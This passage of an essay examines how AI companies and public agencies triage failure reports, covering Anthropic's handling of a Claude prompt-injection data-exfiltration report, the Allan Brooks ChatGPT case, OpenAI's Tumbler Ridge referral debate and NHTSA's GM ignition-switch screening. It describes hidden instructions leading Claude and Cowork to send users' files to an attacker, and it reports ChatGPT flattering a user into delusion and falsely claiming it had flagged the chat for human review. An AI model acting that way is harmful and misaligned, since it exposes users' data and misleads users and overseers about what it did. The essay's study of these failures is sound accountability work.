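The gap can widen when an AI product runs on another firm's model, as many do. Piao and colleagues point out that a reporter may then not know which firm can fix the problem. The maker of the pharmacy chatbot might blame the model, while the model's developer might blame the chatbot maker's instructions. If neither forwards the report, both can truthfully reply that it concerns someone else's system.

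OpenAI has since tried to narrow its own gap with a safety bounty, though reports of users reaching data or functions beyond their permissions still go to the security programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine. For failures outside the safety bounty's listed categories, OpenAI will consider a reward case by case if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This lets researchers seek rewards for failures nobody has named, but the second condition again makes eligibility depend on a fix. An outsider who has found something new often can't say how to fix it, because nobody yet knows why it happens.

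### The Claude data-theft report

Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, found the Claude flaw soon after Anthropic let the assistant run code that connects to the internet. By default, Claude could reach only a short list of approved addresses, mostly sources of software packages. Anthropic's service was also on the list, so the hidden instructions could send a user's files, or the text of an earlier chat, to an attacker's account there.

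Rehberger also suggested that Anthropic ensure the environment in which Claude runs code communicates only with the user's account. This would set a stricter limit on where data can go, without requiring a model that never falls for hidden instructions. By the vendors' own reasoning, the flaw should have counted as a security problem because it had an adversary, a victim and a discrete fix.

Little has been published about the October 2025 decision beyond the reply that closed the ticket after an hour, classifying the report as a model safety issue. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that, after Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic told him the flaw was in scope. Publication may have led Anthropic to reverse its decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and Anthropic might have caught the mistake anyway.

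The cause has to be inferred, and the best evidence is the reply. It suggests that someone took "model safety" on the scope list to cover any attack that works through the model. The May 2026 wording would support that reading, but it is seven months newer than the closure, so the triager may have had a different text.

Two other factors could have encouraged a quick refusal. Anthropic's documentation already warned that attackers could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. A triager who knew this might have considered the risk familiar and accepted. The attack was also unreliable at first. After Rehberger's first attempt worked, Claude refused the hidden instructions for some time, until he found a more reliable version. Anyone who tested the attack and saw Claude refuse might have concluded that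 the only issue was the model's judgment. Rehberger does not say whether anyone tested it during that hour, and the cause he gives, a "process hiccup", is consistent with all of these explanations.

The weakness came up again in January 2026, when Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor, a security firm, showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The list of approved addresses was supposed to prevent this, but Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that it still included Anthropic's own address. PromptArmor traced the problem to the flaw that Rehberger had reported in Claude's chat product and wrote that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026)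 places the original flaw in Claude Code, the programming tool, but Rehberger's description involves chat history and uploaded documents, which supports PromptArmor's version.

Anthropic had warned Cowork's users about prompt injection and advised them not to give the agent access to sensitive files. PromptArmor objected that Cowork was for people without technical training, who could not be expected to recognise an attack, and that Anthropic was also encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. Apostol (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that by 16 January Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine in which Cowork runs.

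The October closure doesn't explain the January problem, because Anthropic reversed the closure within five days and Cowork came out more than ten weeks later. Something else delayed the repair during those weeks. The company may have found the fix harder than Rehberger expected, or given it a low priority because the documentation already covered the risk. Even when good intake gets a report to people who can repair the failure, they can still decide to wait.

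### What Allan Brooks told OpenAI

Allan Brooks reported a failure that involved no attacker. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described the theory to Google's Gemini, which estimated that the chance it was real was close to zero.

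Brooks first tried to report the problem through ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI in January 2025, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words. Adler's analysis, which *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reposts in part, quotes ChatGPT's claims that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was awaiting human review. Both claims were false. ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether it had gained the ability to file such reports and asked the company. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*. A less sceptical user would have stopped there, and OpenAI's staff would never have received a report.

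Brooks then emailed OpenAI's support team. He described what ChatGPT had told him, offered full transcripts and warned that other people might not get away before being harmed. According to Adler, he first received an automated screening message, then a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored about him. Brooks wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for immediate escalation to the Trust & Safety or legal team. He then received a general message about hallucinations, which encouraged him to use the thumbs-down button on bad answers.

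Adler's account, as reposted, stops there, but the correspondence seems to have continued. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes a support agent who eventually told him that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) quotes more of the same reply, including an acknowledgement of the "gravity of the situation". Milton thought that a person had probably written it, though the signature had no surname. Someone at the support desk therefore apparently understood the report. Brooks is a party to the lawsuit and presumably supplied the email to both sources, so they do not independently confirm it.

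The complaint also differs from Adler's account on who sent the earlier messages. Adler describes the advice about names and memories as a personal reply from OpenAI to Brooks, but the complaint describes everything before the agent's message as automated. Adler's account implies that a person read a report of psychological harm and answered a different question, while the complaint implies that software matched the report to the wrong script and no person misjudged it until later.

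OpenAI's public response does not resolve this, because it addresses the chatbot's behaviour and not the support team's. A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. In its statement on mental-health lawsuits, OpenAI likewise describes work on ChatGPT's training.

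The first replies missed the point and a later one did not, but the record doesn't show whether anyone passed the report to safety staff. Adler concluded that support had failed to escalate the case, but he had already left the company and could not follow a ticket through its internal systems.

The support desk's lack of a category for what Brooks was describing is a more likely explanation for the poor replies than a lack of evidence. Brooks offered the transcripts, and anyone who opened them could have seen the problem. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on one of the conversations, they flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for over-validating Brooks. The two replies dealt with personalisation and hallucination, both common complaints, and Brooks's email contained words that fit either. Lipsky observed the same sorting by familiar type in overloaded public offices.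 Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the support scripts, however, so this explanation remains a guess.

Other reporting makes the guess more plausible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025, two months before Brooks wrote. The senders described extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But according to a further extract from the article in *Chatbot Psychosis*, the company's investigations team was still looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and was not searching conversations for psychological distress. So some people at OpenAI had noticed the new type of failure before Brooks reported it, but either the news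 had not reached the support desk or the staff there had no instructions for acting on it.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a special route for conversations in which its systems detect a user planning to harm other people. A small trained team reviews the case and can ban the account. Because that route depends on detecting a dangerous user, it doesn't fit Brooks's report of a dangerous product that had harmed him. The usual argument for excluding jailbreaks doesn't fit his case either. Google plays jailbreaks down because they affect only the "user's own session", which is reassuring when the user is the attacker, but all the direct harm to Brooks came from his own sessions.

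One man's correspondence can't establish how OpenAI generally treats such reports. The only systematic test is small and comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in September 2025, in which researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old to submit 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's form. They received one reply in two weeks, and it did not indicate which report it was answering. The test used only one account, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. Still, the result suggests that Brooks's difficulty in getting a relevant answer was not unusual.

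OpenAI's newer safety bounty might not have helped Brooks much either. He could have shown a direct path to user harm, but he would have struggled to name a discrete remedy. OpenAI's own researchers suggested one after a study of heavy users published in March 2025. They proposed prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea made no progress for months. Brooks, who was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, had no way of knowing about the proposal.

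## Why can closing a report be the safe choice for the person who decides?

A support agent who escalated Allan Brooks's email to OpenAI's safety staff would have had to explain why an over-agreeable chatbot was an emergency, while sending a stock reply would have required no explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone there weighed the options this way. But in a simple model, this difference in personal risk can lead reasonable staff to close reports that their employer would want them to keep open.

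### When escalation is worth its cost

Suppose a triager can either escalate a report or close it, and p is the chance that the report describes a real and important failure. Let E be the cost of a wrong escalation and M the cost of a wrong closure (a missed failure). Escalating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. Closing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

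p × M > (1 − p) × E

Adding p × E to both sides gives p × (E + M) > E, so the triager should escalate when

p > E / (E + M)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It depends only on how large M is compared with E.

If a hypothetical company loses 1 unit, roughly an engineer's afternoon, from a wrong escalation and 200 units from a wrong closure, it should escalate any report with more than a 1/201 chance (about 0.5%) of describing a real problem. An engineer should therefore look at a report even if about 199 out of 200 similar reports turn out to be nothing.

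The triager faces different losses. Engineers notice every wrong escalation, so the triager bears the full loss of 1. Most wrong closures are never discovered. If only 2% are discovered, and the triager then bears the full loss of 200, the triager's expected loss from a wrong closure is 4. The threshold for escalating a report therefore rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

The triager closes a report defensively when its chance of being real is between 0.5% and 20%. Below that range the company would close it too, and above it the triager would escalate it anyway. If 1,000 reports each have a 5% chance of being real, escalating them all would waste 950 afternoons, which counts as 950 units of harm to the company. Closing them all would miss 50 real failures and do 10,000 units of harm. But the triager can expect only one of those 50 to come to light, which would do the triager 200 units of harm,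 compared with 950 from annoying the engineers by escalating everything. Closing everything is therefore much less harmful to the triager than escalating everything, but about ten times as harmful to the company.

The gap between the company's threshold and the triager's is widest for the worst failures, because a triager can rarely lose more than a job, however many people a missed failure hurts. If the company's loss from a wrong closure rises from 200 to 20,000 and the triager's penalty stays the same, the company's threshold falls to 0.005% while the triager's stays at 20%.

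A triager's conscience narrows the gap. If a triager gives even a tenth of full weight to the wrong closures that nobody will discover, M is about 24 instead of 4, and the threshold is about 4%. The model therefore doesn't predict that conscientious triagers will close every report.

An engineer who receives a worthless report may complain the next morning, but when a triager wrongly closes a report, usually no one complains. A triager who learns from these reactions will drift towards closing reports, even without calculating that it is the safer choice, and may sincerely believe that the closed reports were worthless.

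Small changes in working conditions move the threshold a long way, as these variations on the example show:

| Whose costs, and under what conditions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The company | 0.5% |
| A triager who answers for 2% of wrong closures | 20% |
| The same triager, if resentful engineers double the cost of a wrong escalation | 33% |
| The same triager, if each escalation instead takes 1 unit of extra work | 40% |
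| A triager who answers for 20% of wrong closures, perhaps after a scandal | 2.4% |
| A triager who answers for 50%, because the reporter has a large audience | 1% |

### Mistakes that nobody sees

The 2% in the example is a guess. A real figure would be hard to get because a company can't count wrong closures it never discovers. Public agencies have learned of some of their wrong closures, including those of car-defect complaints and FBI tips, only after people died.

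Prendergast (2003) argued in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that officials have a reason to give in to clients when their employer learns about staff errors mainly from complaints. Someone wrongly refused a benefit will protest, while someone who wrongly receives one will keep quiet, so an official can avoid trouble by saying yes.

Prendergast's reasoning seems to predict that triagers will give reporters what they want, but it leads to defensive closure if the triager's manager hears more from engineers than from reporters. Engineers can complain about every wrong escalation, while reporters can complain about a wrong closure only if they know enough to contest it and can find someone to listen. The users whom the failure might hurt don't know that the report exists.

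It also suggests that triagers will treat reporters differently. A researcher with a widely read blog can make a wrong closure public, which brings the triager's threshold close to the company's. This may also help explain why Zheng and colleagues found an advantage for reporters with higher reputations. Triagers may worry more about ignoring these reporters without being more inclined to believe them.

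In Prendergast's model, agencies also adapt to pressure from complaints by ignoring some legitimate ones, delaying decisions too long and biasing their oversight against clients. These responses are efficient in the model because staff would otherwise give in too easily. Prendergast (2016) also argues, in *Bureaucratic Responses*, that agencies whose services have no price ignore the most credible complaints.

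If AI companies behaved like this, appealing against a closure would achieve little. In the one well-documented appeal, however, Anthropic accepted within five days that it should not have closed the Claude ticket. Prendergast's results also come from economic theory about public services. A company has a reason to listen that a welfare office lacks, because a good report saves it from harm.

### Trouble with colleagues

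Survey evidence suggests that people make worse decisions to avoid friction at work. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year had "a defensive component", meaning that they had put protecting themselves ahead of the organisation's interests. The average was 2.5. About 80% of managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

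Almost 300 managers gave a usable example. In 35% of the examples, managers wanted to avoid conflict with peers or subordinates, and in 19% they gave way to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, despite expecting the decision to harm the service. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. A lack of staff or other resources accounted for only 13% of the examples, although many managers said the remedy was more resources or information.

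If triagers behave like the managers studied by Artinger and colleagues, hiring more of them won't remove defensive closures. How engineers react to a false alarm may matter more. Artinger and colleagues found that managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that looked for the cause of a failure instead of a culprit. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors in the full model explained about 13% of the variation between managers.

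Artinger and colleagues consider the 2.5 figure conservative, because people are reluctant to admit such decisions and managers with something to hide may not have forwarded the invitation. But the survey question opened with the statement that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have encouraged managers to report more. A decision with a defensive component may also have been mostly sound. The figure may not apply to triage either, because it covers a manager's ten biggest decisions of the year, and a triager might make ten small ones in a morning.

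The survey could not show that blame causes defensive decisions, since managers who make many of them might, for example, create teams where people blame each other. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, tested the causal link in a scenario experiment with 315 managers. Defensive decisions increased when people feared punishment for admitting mistakes or doubts (low psychological safety) and their leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader offset low psychological safety, but made no further difference when safety was high.

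UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) objects that the hypotheses seem to test correlation, not causation. An experiment that varies the scenario can establish a cause, but managers may act differently in an imagined situation than when a real colleague is angry with them.

### The work of making a case

Passing a report on usually takes more work than closing it, because someone has to reproduce the failure and write it up. Call this extra work c. The triager has to do it whether or not the report proves real, so escalation is worthwhile only when p × M > (1 − p) × E + c. The threshold becomes

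p > (E + c) / (E + M)

In the example, where E = 1 and M = 4 for the triager, one unit of extra work raises the triager's threshold from 20% to 40%. Four units raise it to 100%, so the triager gains nothing by escalating even a report that is certainly real. The same four units would raise the company's threshold only to about 2.5%.

A report of a failure that nobody has named is likely to take a lot of work to forward. The triager has no template for the write-up, may not know how to reproduce the behaviour, and has to find out which team might be responsible. HackerOne's manual establishes that forwarding a report requires this work, but not how long it takes or how often it deters an analyst.

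Measuring triagers' speed further discourages them from doing the extra work. A triager with a target of 40 tickets a day will fall well behind after spending two hours on one strange report, and a wrong closure counts towards the target as much as a correct one. Lipsky described the same preference for countable work in public agencies. Whether it causes wrong closures at AI companies can only be inferred, because the published manuals don't cover how employers judge individual triagers.

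### Legal consequences of knowing

Acknowledging a failure can create obligations. Once a competent employee has recorded that a report is serious, a court may ask why the company didn't act on it. Some laws also require companies to report certain incidents. The company's lawyers might therefore prefer staff to use the word "confirmed" sparingly.

Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, describe a related problem among public officials, who may do nothing, or choose a worse course, because they fear personal losses from acting in the public interest. But a triager is unlikely to face a lawsuit personally, so legal pressure would more probably come through company instructions. The comparison also calls for caution because most managers in the German survey, unlike most physicians, did not consider legal consequences an important driver of defensive decisions.

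Legal risk can also favour escalation. If a failure later injures someone, a record that an employee read the warning and closed it could be worse for the company than a record of a cautious investigation. Which risk matters more depends on the law and on whether anyone ever sees the file.

### When the safe choice is to say yes

Some overworked officials approve too much rather than reject too much. US patent examiners spend about 19 hours on an average application, and the law entitles the applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse. Refusing therefore takes more work than approving, because the examiner has to search for earlier inventions, explain why they rule out the patent and answer the applicant's objections.

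Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman tested the effect of time pressure in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017) by following the same patent examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

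This is stronger evidence than a survey because it compares examiners with themselves and uses their actual decisions. It supports the model's claim about work, that people who are short of time choose the outcome that takes less of it. At a patent office that outcome is granting the patent, and at an intake desk it is usually closing the report. The study is less informative about blame, since an examiner might grant a weak patent out of haste rather than self-protection.

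Defensive medicine is a clearer example of fear leading to action. A 2005 study by Studdert and colleagues, which the German survey cites, found that 93% of US doctors practised some form of it, such as ordering unnecessary scans. Patients may sue over a missed cancer, but few sue over a scan that finds nothing.

Blame can also shift the threshold within a single service. In England, a toddler named Peter Connelly died in 2007 after months of abuse, although social workers and doctors had seen him many times. The case became a national scandal in November 2008, and the government had the local head of children's services removed. In the year to March 2010, referrals to children's social care rose by about a tenth from the previous year, and applications to take children into care rose by more than a third.

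In the model, this would be a rise in M: social workers had seen how severely the public and the government could punish a missed case, so they acted on weaker signs. But relatives, teachers and neighbours may also have reported more after reading the news, and many of the additional children may have needed protection all along. The increase shows that the number of cases social workers pursue can change quickly without any change in how many children are abused, but it does not show that social workers had become too cautious.

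These comparisons make the model more useful but also easier to misuse. Almost any decision looks defensive if a researcher chooses which drawbacks to count after seeing the outcome. To test the model fairly, the researcher has to establish beforehand which mistakes will come to light and which choice takes more work. At most AI intake desks, both considerations probably favour closure, although a death that journalists trace to a dismissed report could reverse this within weeks.

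### Error, inexperience and a full queue

A wrong closure doesn't prove that the triager was acting defensively. Suppose a triager fully shares the company's interests and closes 1,000 reports that each have a 0.3% chance of being real. Each closure is reasonable because 0.3% is below the company's threshold for keeping a report open, but about three of the closures will still be wrong. Anyone who later reviews those three reports will find warning signs that seemed insignificant when they were mixed in with the other 997.

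Lack of skill leads to a different mistake, misjudging p, which can happen without any fear of blame. A security analyst who knows little about language models may think a report has almost no chance of being real when a specialist would put the chance at 30%. This is more likely with new types of failure, because even good analysts lack experience of them.

Correct rationing is the hardest of these to separate from self-protection. The 0.5% threshold assumes that engineers lose only an afternoon by taking another report. If they instead have time for only 50 reports a week, and the weakest report already in their full queue has a 10% chance of being real, adding one with a 5% chance would push out a better one. Assuming the potential harm is similar, the company should then want the triager to put the 5% report aside, even though 5% is well within the range where rejection counted as defensive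 in the earlier example.

Rationing engineers' time justifies leaving a report out of this week's queue, but not recording it as false or deleting it. A company could also hire more engineers, but it may not see why it should if it never learns what it has missed.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking triagers to record how likely a report is to be real before they decide what to do with it. Defensive triagers would close reports that they themselves rated at 5% or 10%, even when engineers had time to look at them. Unskilled triagers would give low ratings to reports that specialists rated highly. Under correct rationing, the rating below which triagers close reports would rise and fall with the engineers' workload. The ratings would have to stay hidden from the triagers' managers, because triagers might otherwise adjust them to match their decisions.

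### OpenAI's decision not to call the police

Police say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without alerting the police. This is a rare case in which the public knows something about how an AI company's staff debated whether to pass on an ambiguous warning. It differs from an outside report of a flaw in an AI system because the warning came from OpenAI's own software and concerned a dangerous user.

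OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

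Who made the decision is in dispute. The Decoder attributes it to OpenAI's management. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints filed by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. British Columbia's complaint alleges that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

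OpenAI rejects this account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, had no part in the original decision and that the investigators don't report to Lehane. Kwon said that investigators and lawyers, who report to him, define and apply the referral standards, and that political and public relations considerations play no role.

The allegations are weaker than their number suggests. The school complaints make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it firsthand. British Columbia's claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so it does not independently confirm the newspaper's account.

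If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators were willing to escalate the case but people above them were not. Kwon's account is that investigators and lawyers applied a demanding standard, which would mean the rule itself was at least partly responsible for the reluctance to escalate. Neither side describes a frontline reviewer who closed the case to stay out of trouble, and on either account, encouraging frontline staff to speak up would not have been enough.

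Senior managers have their own reasons to avoid a wrong escalation. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it may report users to the police if they threaten others. Al-Sibai describes the angry reaction in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. It came two months after the decision about the account, so it cannot have influenced that decision, but executives could have foreseen something similar. Public anger about surveillance falls mainly on a company's leaders, whereas a triager who sends an engineer a worthless bug report annoys only the engineer.

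A wrong referral can also seriously harm the user by sending armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime story. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 users who describe shootings to a chatbot goes on to attack someone. Referring them all would expose 9,999 harmless people to the police for each attacker. OpenAI's staff had more information than this because they could read the conversations. But not referring an account could still be a reasonable judgment about privacy and danger, even though a terrible event followed.

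A shortage of staff seems a less likely explanation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing messages. That could explain why OpenAI misses some accounts, but about a dozen people discussed this account.

The reviewers could also ban the account, an option that the threshold model leaves out. A ban enforces the company's rules without the controversy of a police referral, but it does little to protect people outside the platform. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after police released the attacker's name. An intake desk can make a similar compromise when it thanks a reporter, records the report as "informative" and leaves the failure unfixed.

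OpenAI has since changed its standard, which had required evidence that a user might never put into a chat. O'Leary wrote that reviewers can now refer a case even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

Her letter of 26 February 2026 says that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. But the company did not alert the police to the banned account before the attack. Looser criteria for new cases do not change decisions on old ones unless someone reopens them, and the letter does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

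OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026). The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge, as child protection referrals in England did after Peter Connelly's death. The total also doesn't show how many of the referred users posed any danger.

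## What went wrong at public complaint and tip lines?

AI companies publish almost nothing about reports they have wrongly closed. Two US agencies had to explain such mistakes in public because people died after staff had set warnings aside. Auditors and members of Congress questioned the officials involved, so both cases show in unusual detail how reports get wrongly closed.

The first case is the General Motors (GM) ignition switch defect. In February 2014, GM began a recall that grew to 8.7 million US vehicles because the switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" on the road, sometimes when the driver's knee touched the key ring. This stopped the engine, cut the power steering and disabled the air bags, which might then not inflate in a crash. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

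The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects drivers' complaints and can order recalls, had received complaints about the switch since 2003. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at NHTSA's parent department, the Department of Transportation (DOT), examines why the agency had not acted on them.

### One screener and 330 complaints a day

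At the time of the audit, one NHTSA employee read every complaint first and decided which to send to eight advanced screeners. The agency received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. The employee forwarded about 10%, a figure the auditors confirmed by checking a week of his work. The other 90% stayed in a database that the advanced screeners could search, but four of the eight said they did not do so consistently. In *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects*, Inspector General Scovel (2015) told senators that this left the office vulnerable to "a single point of failure".

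The auditors wrote that the first screener spent about half the day on other duties and judged each complaint in seconds. They did not give his hours, but Vehicle Service Pros' *NHTSA under fire for its recall management processes* puts his screening time at four hours a day, half of an eight-hour day. Four hours allows about 44 seconds for each of 330 complaints.

The 44-second figure explains less about the GM failure than it seems to, because it comes from the year of the recall, when publicity may have prompted more people to complain. In 2012, the office received 178 complaints a day, which would have allowed about 81 seconds for each. NHTSA also didn't introduce this two-stage screening until October 2010, seven years after the first complaints about the switch.

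The first screener had no formal guidance. He forwarded most complaints about air bags that failed to inflate or about seat belts, and gave priority to failures that came without warning. He gave lower priority to engine trouble and did not forward complaints he believed an existing recall covered. Each habit is sensible, but the GM defect could look urgent or routine depending on whether the driver reported an air bag failure or engine trouble. Scope lists for AI reports can cause the same problem, as the Claude ticket showed.

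Between early 2013 and the recall, NHTSA received 926 complaints about the affected vehicles. The first screener forwarded 27 of them, or 3%, far below his usual 10%. The 926 covered every kind of fault in those cars, and many may have been minor, so the low rate may not mean he screened them badly. The advanced screeners' handling of the 27 is more troubling. Eleven were about front air bags that had allegedly failed to inflate, and the screeners took none of these further, recording "no actionable trend indicated" or "minimal hazard".

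### One defect under several codes

NHTSA also receives reports from manufacturers, which classify them with 24 codes, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. Its staff declined to advise manufacturers on which code to use. Drivers chose from a separate list of 18 parts, and the first screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong ones. As a result, evidence about the GM switch ended up in several places:

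| Received | What the document described | Code | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine shut off when the driver's knee hit the keys | Unknown or other; headlight switch | NHTSA's contractors |
| March 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling | GM |
| February 2007 | Keys could turn by accident and cut electrical power | Steering | GM |
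| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice turned off when a GM employee's knee hit the key ring | Electrical | GM |
| June 2007 | A Cobalt's air bags failed in a fatal crash, and police suspected the ignition switch | None of the listed parts | GM |

Most of these codes are defensible, apart from the headlight switch. But an analyst who counted reports under only one of them would have missed some of the evidence.

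The police report in the last row shows that someone could still find the pattern in public complaints. A Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignition switches turning off while the car was moving. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper concluded that the key had probably turned to "accessory" and prevented the air bags from inflating.

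Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report in 2007, and neither recorded this explanation. One of them, an air bag investigator, noticed that the car's power had been in "accessory" mode but attributed the failure to the long delay between the first and last impacts. Better codes would not have corrected that judgment. Lack of expertise also contributed, as three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them.

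Some evidence went unread simply because of its file format. In 2012, GM began submitting documents as .docx files, and the program NHTSA used to select reports for review could not read them. Of 13 later Cobalt reports that the auditors thought might involve the switch, staff read only one before the recall, and they did not notice the format problem until afterwards.

### A preference for cases that end in a recall

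In September 2007, a screener did notice the air bag failures and proposed an investigation of the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. The proposal didn't identify the switch as the cause. A review panel rejected it that November and recorded no reason. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unworn seat belts and the cars leaving the road.

At the same meeting, an air bag investigator argued that drivers of these cars complained about air bags roughly as often as drivers of similar models. The comparison was sensible, but its result depended on which reports staff counted. When NHTSA compared 22 vehicles in 2011, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints, but in manufacturers' reports it ranked fourth for deaths and second for injuries.

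The panel asked staff to keep monitoring the issue, and a senior enforcement official wanted more information quickly because people had died. The screener responsible for the monitoring left in 2008, and nobody took it over. In 2010, another screener considered reviving the proposal but dropped it because the complaint rate had fallen.

The auditors also found that managers preferred investigations likely to end in a recall. About 70% of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 ended in one. One division chief said that repeatedly opening investigations that didn't lead to a recall could damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. In 2013, the office declined to investigate headlamp failures despite about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow.

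Screeners learned from these refusals. One told the auditors that he proposed only the cases most likely to succeed, to avoid wasted work. Earlier proposals about hood latches had failed, so another screener did not propose investigating hoods that flew open on the road. Raaphorst and Loyens reported the same habit among inspectors. In the threshold model, the screeners were responding to the effort of making a case that someone else would reject.

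A 70% success rate can mean that an office chooses its cases well or that it opens only the obvious ones. NHTSA's screening chief also expected screeners to identify a defect's root cause before proposing an investigation, although the agency's lawyers said that severity and frequency could be enough to force a recall. This requirement is hardest to meet for a new type of failure, because it often takes an investigation to find the cause. OpenAI's safety bounty creates a similar obstacle for failures outside its listed categories.

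The preference for likely recalls may not explain the 2007 decision. The 70% figure comes from later years, and the reasons staff remembered were about seat belts and crash conditions. Without a written reason, the auditors could not tell how much the prospect of a recall had mattered.

### What had changed by 2023

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. In a November 2016 letter, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) confirmed that NHTSA had completed 12 of them. Drivers could now attach photographs and police reports to complaints. If a screener left, the division chief had to reassign the issues they had been monitoring. Proposals still undecided after six weeks went automatically to the review panel.

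The recommendation for quality control of complaint screening was still open. NHTSA had proposed suitable changes but had not implemented them. In a separate audit that February, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA had also written a training plan after a 2011 audit but had not carried it out.

The DOT Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). NHTSA had reorganised its investigators by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system, which should make it easier for one team to connect a carmaker's stalling engines with its failed air bags. More complaints also seemed to pass the first reading. Of 75,267 complaints in 2019, 32,482 (43%) needed further substantive review, although this figure may not measure the same step as the earlier 10%.

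NHTSA's defect investigation office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but it opened about as many investigations as before, averaging 18 preliminary evaluations a year from 2015 to 2017 and 17 from 2018 to 2021. These numbers may understate its work, because manufacturers often agreed to a recall before the office opened an investigation.

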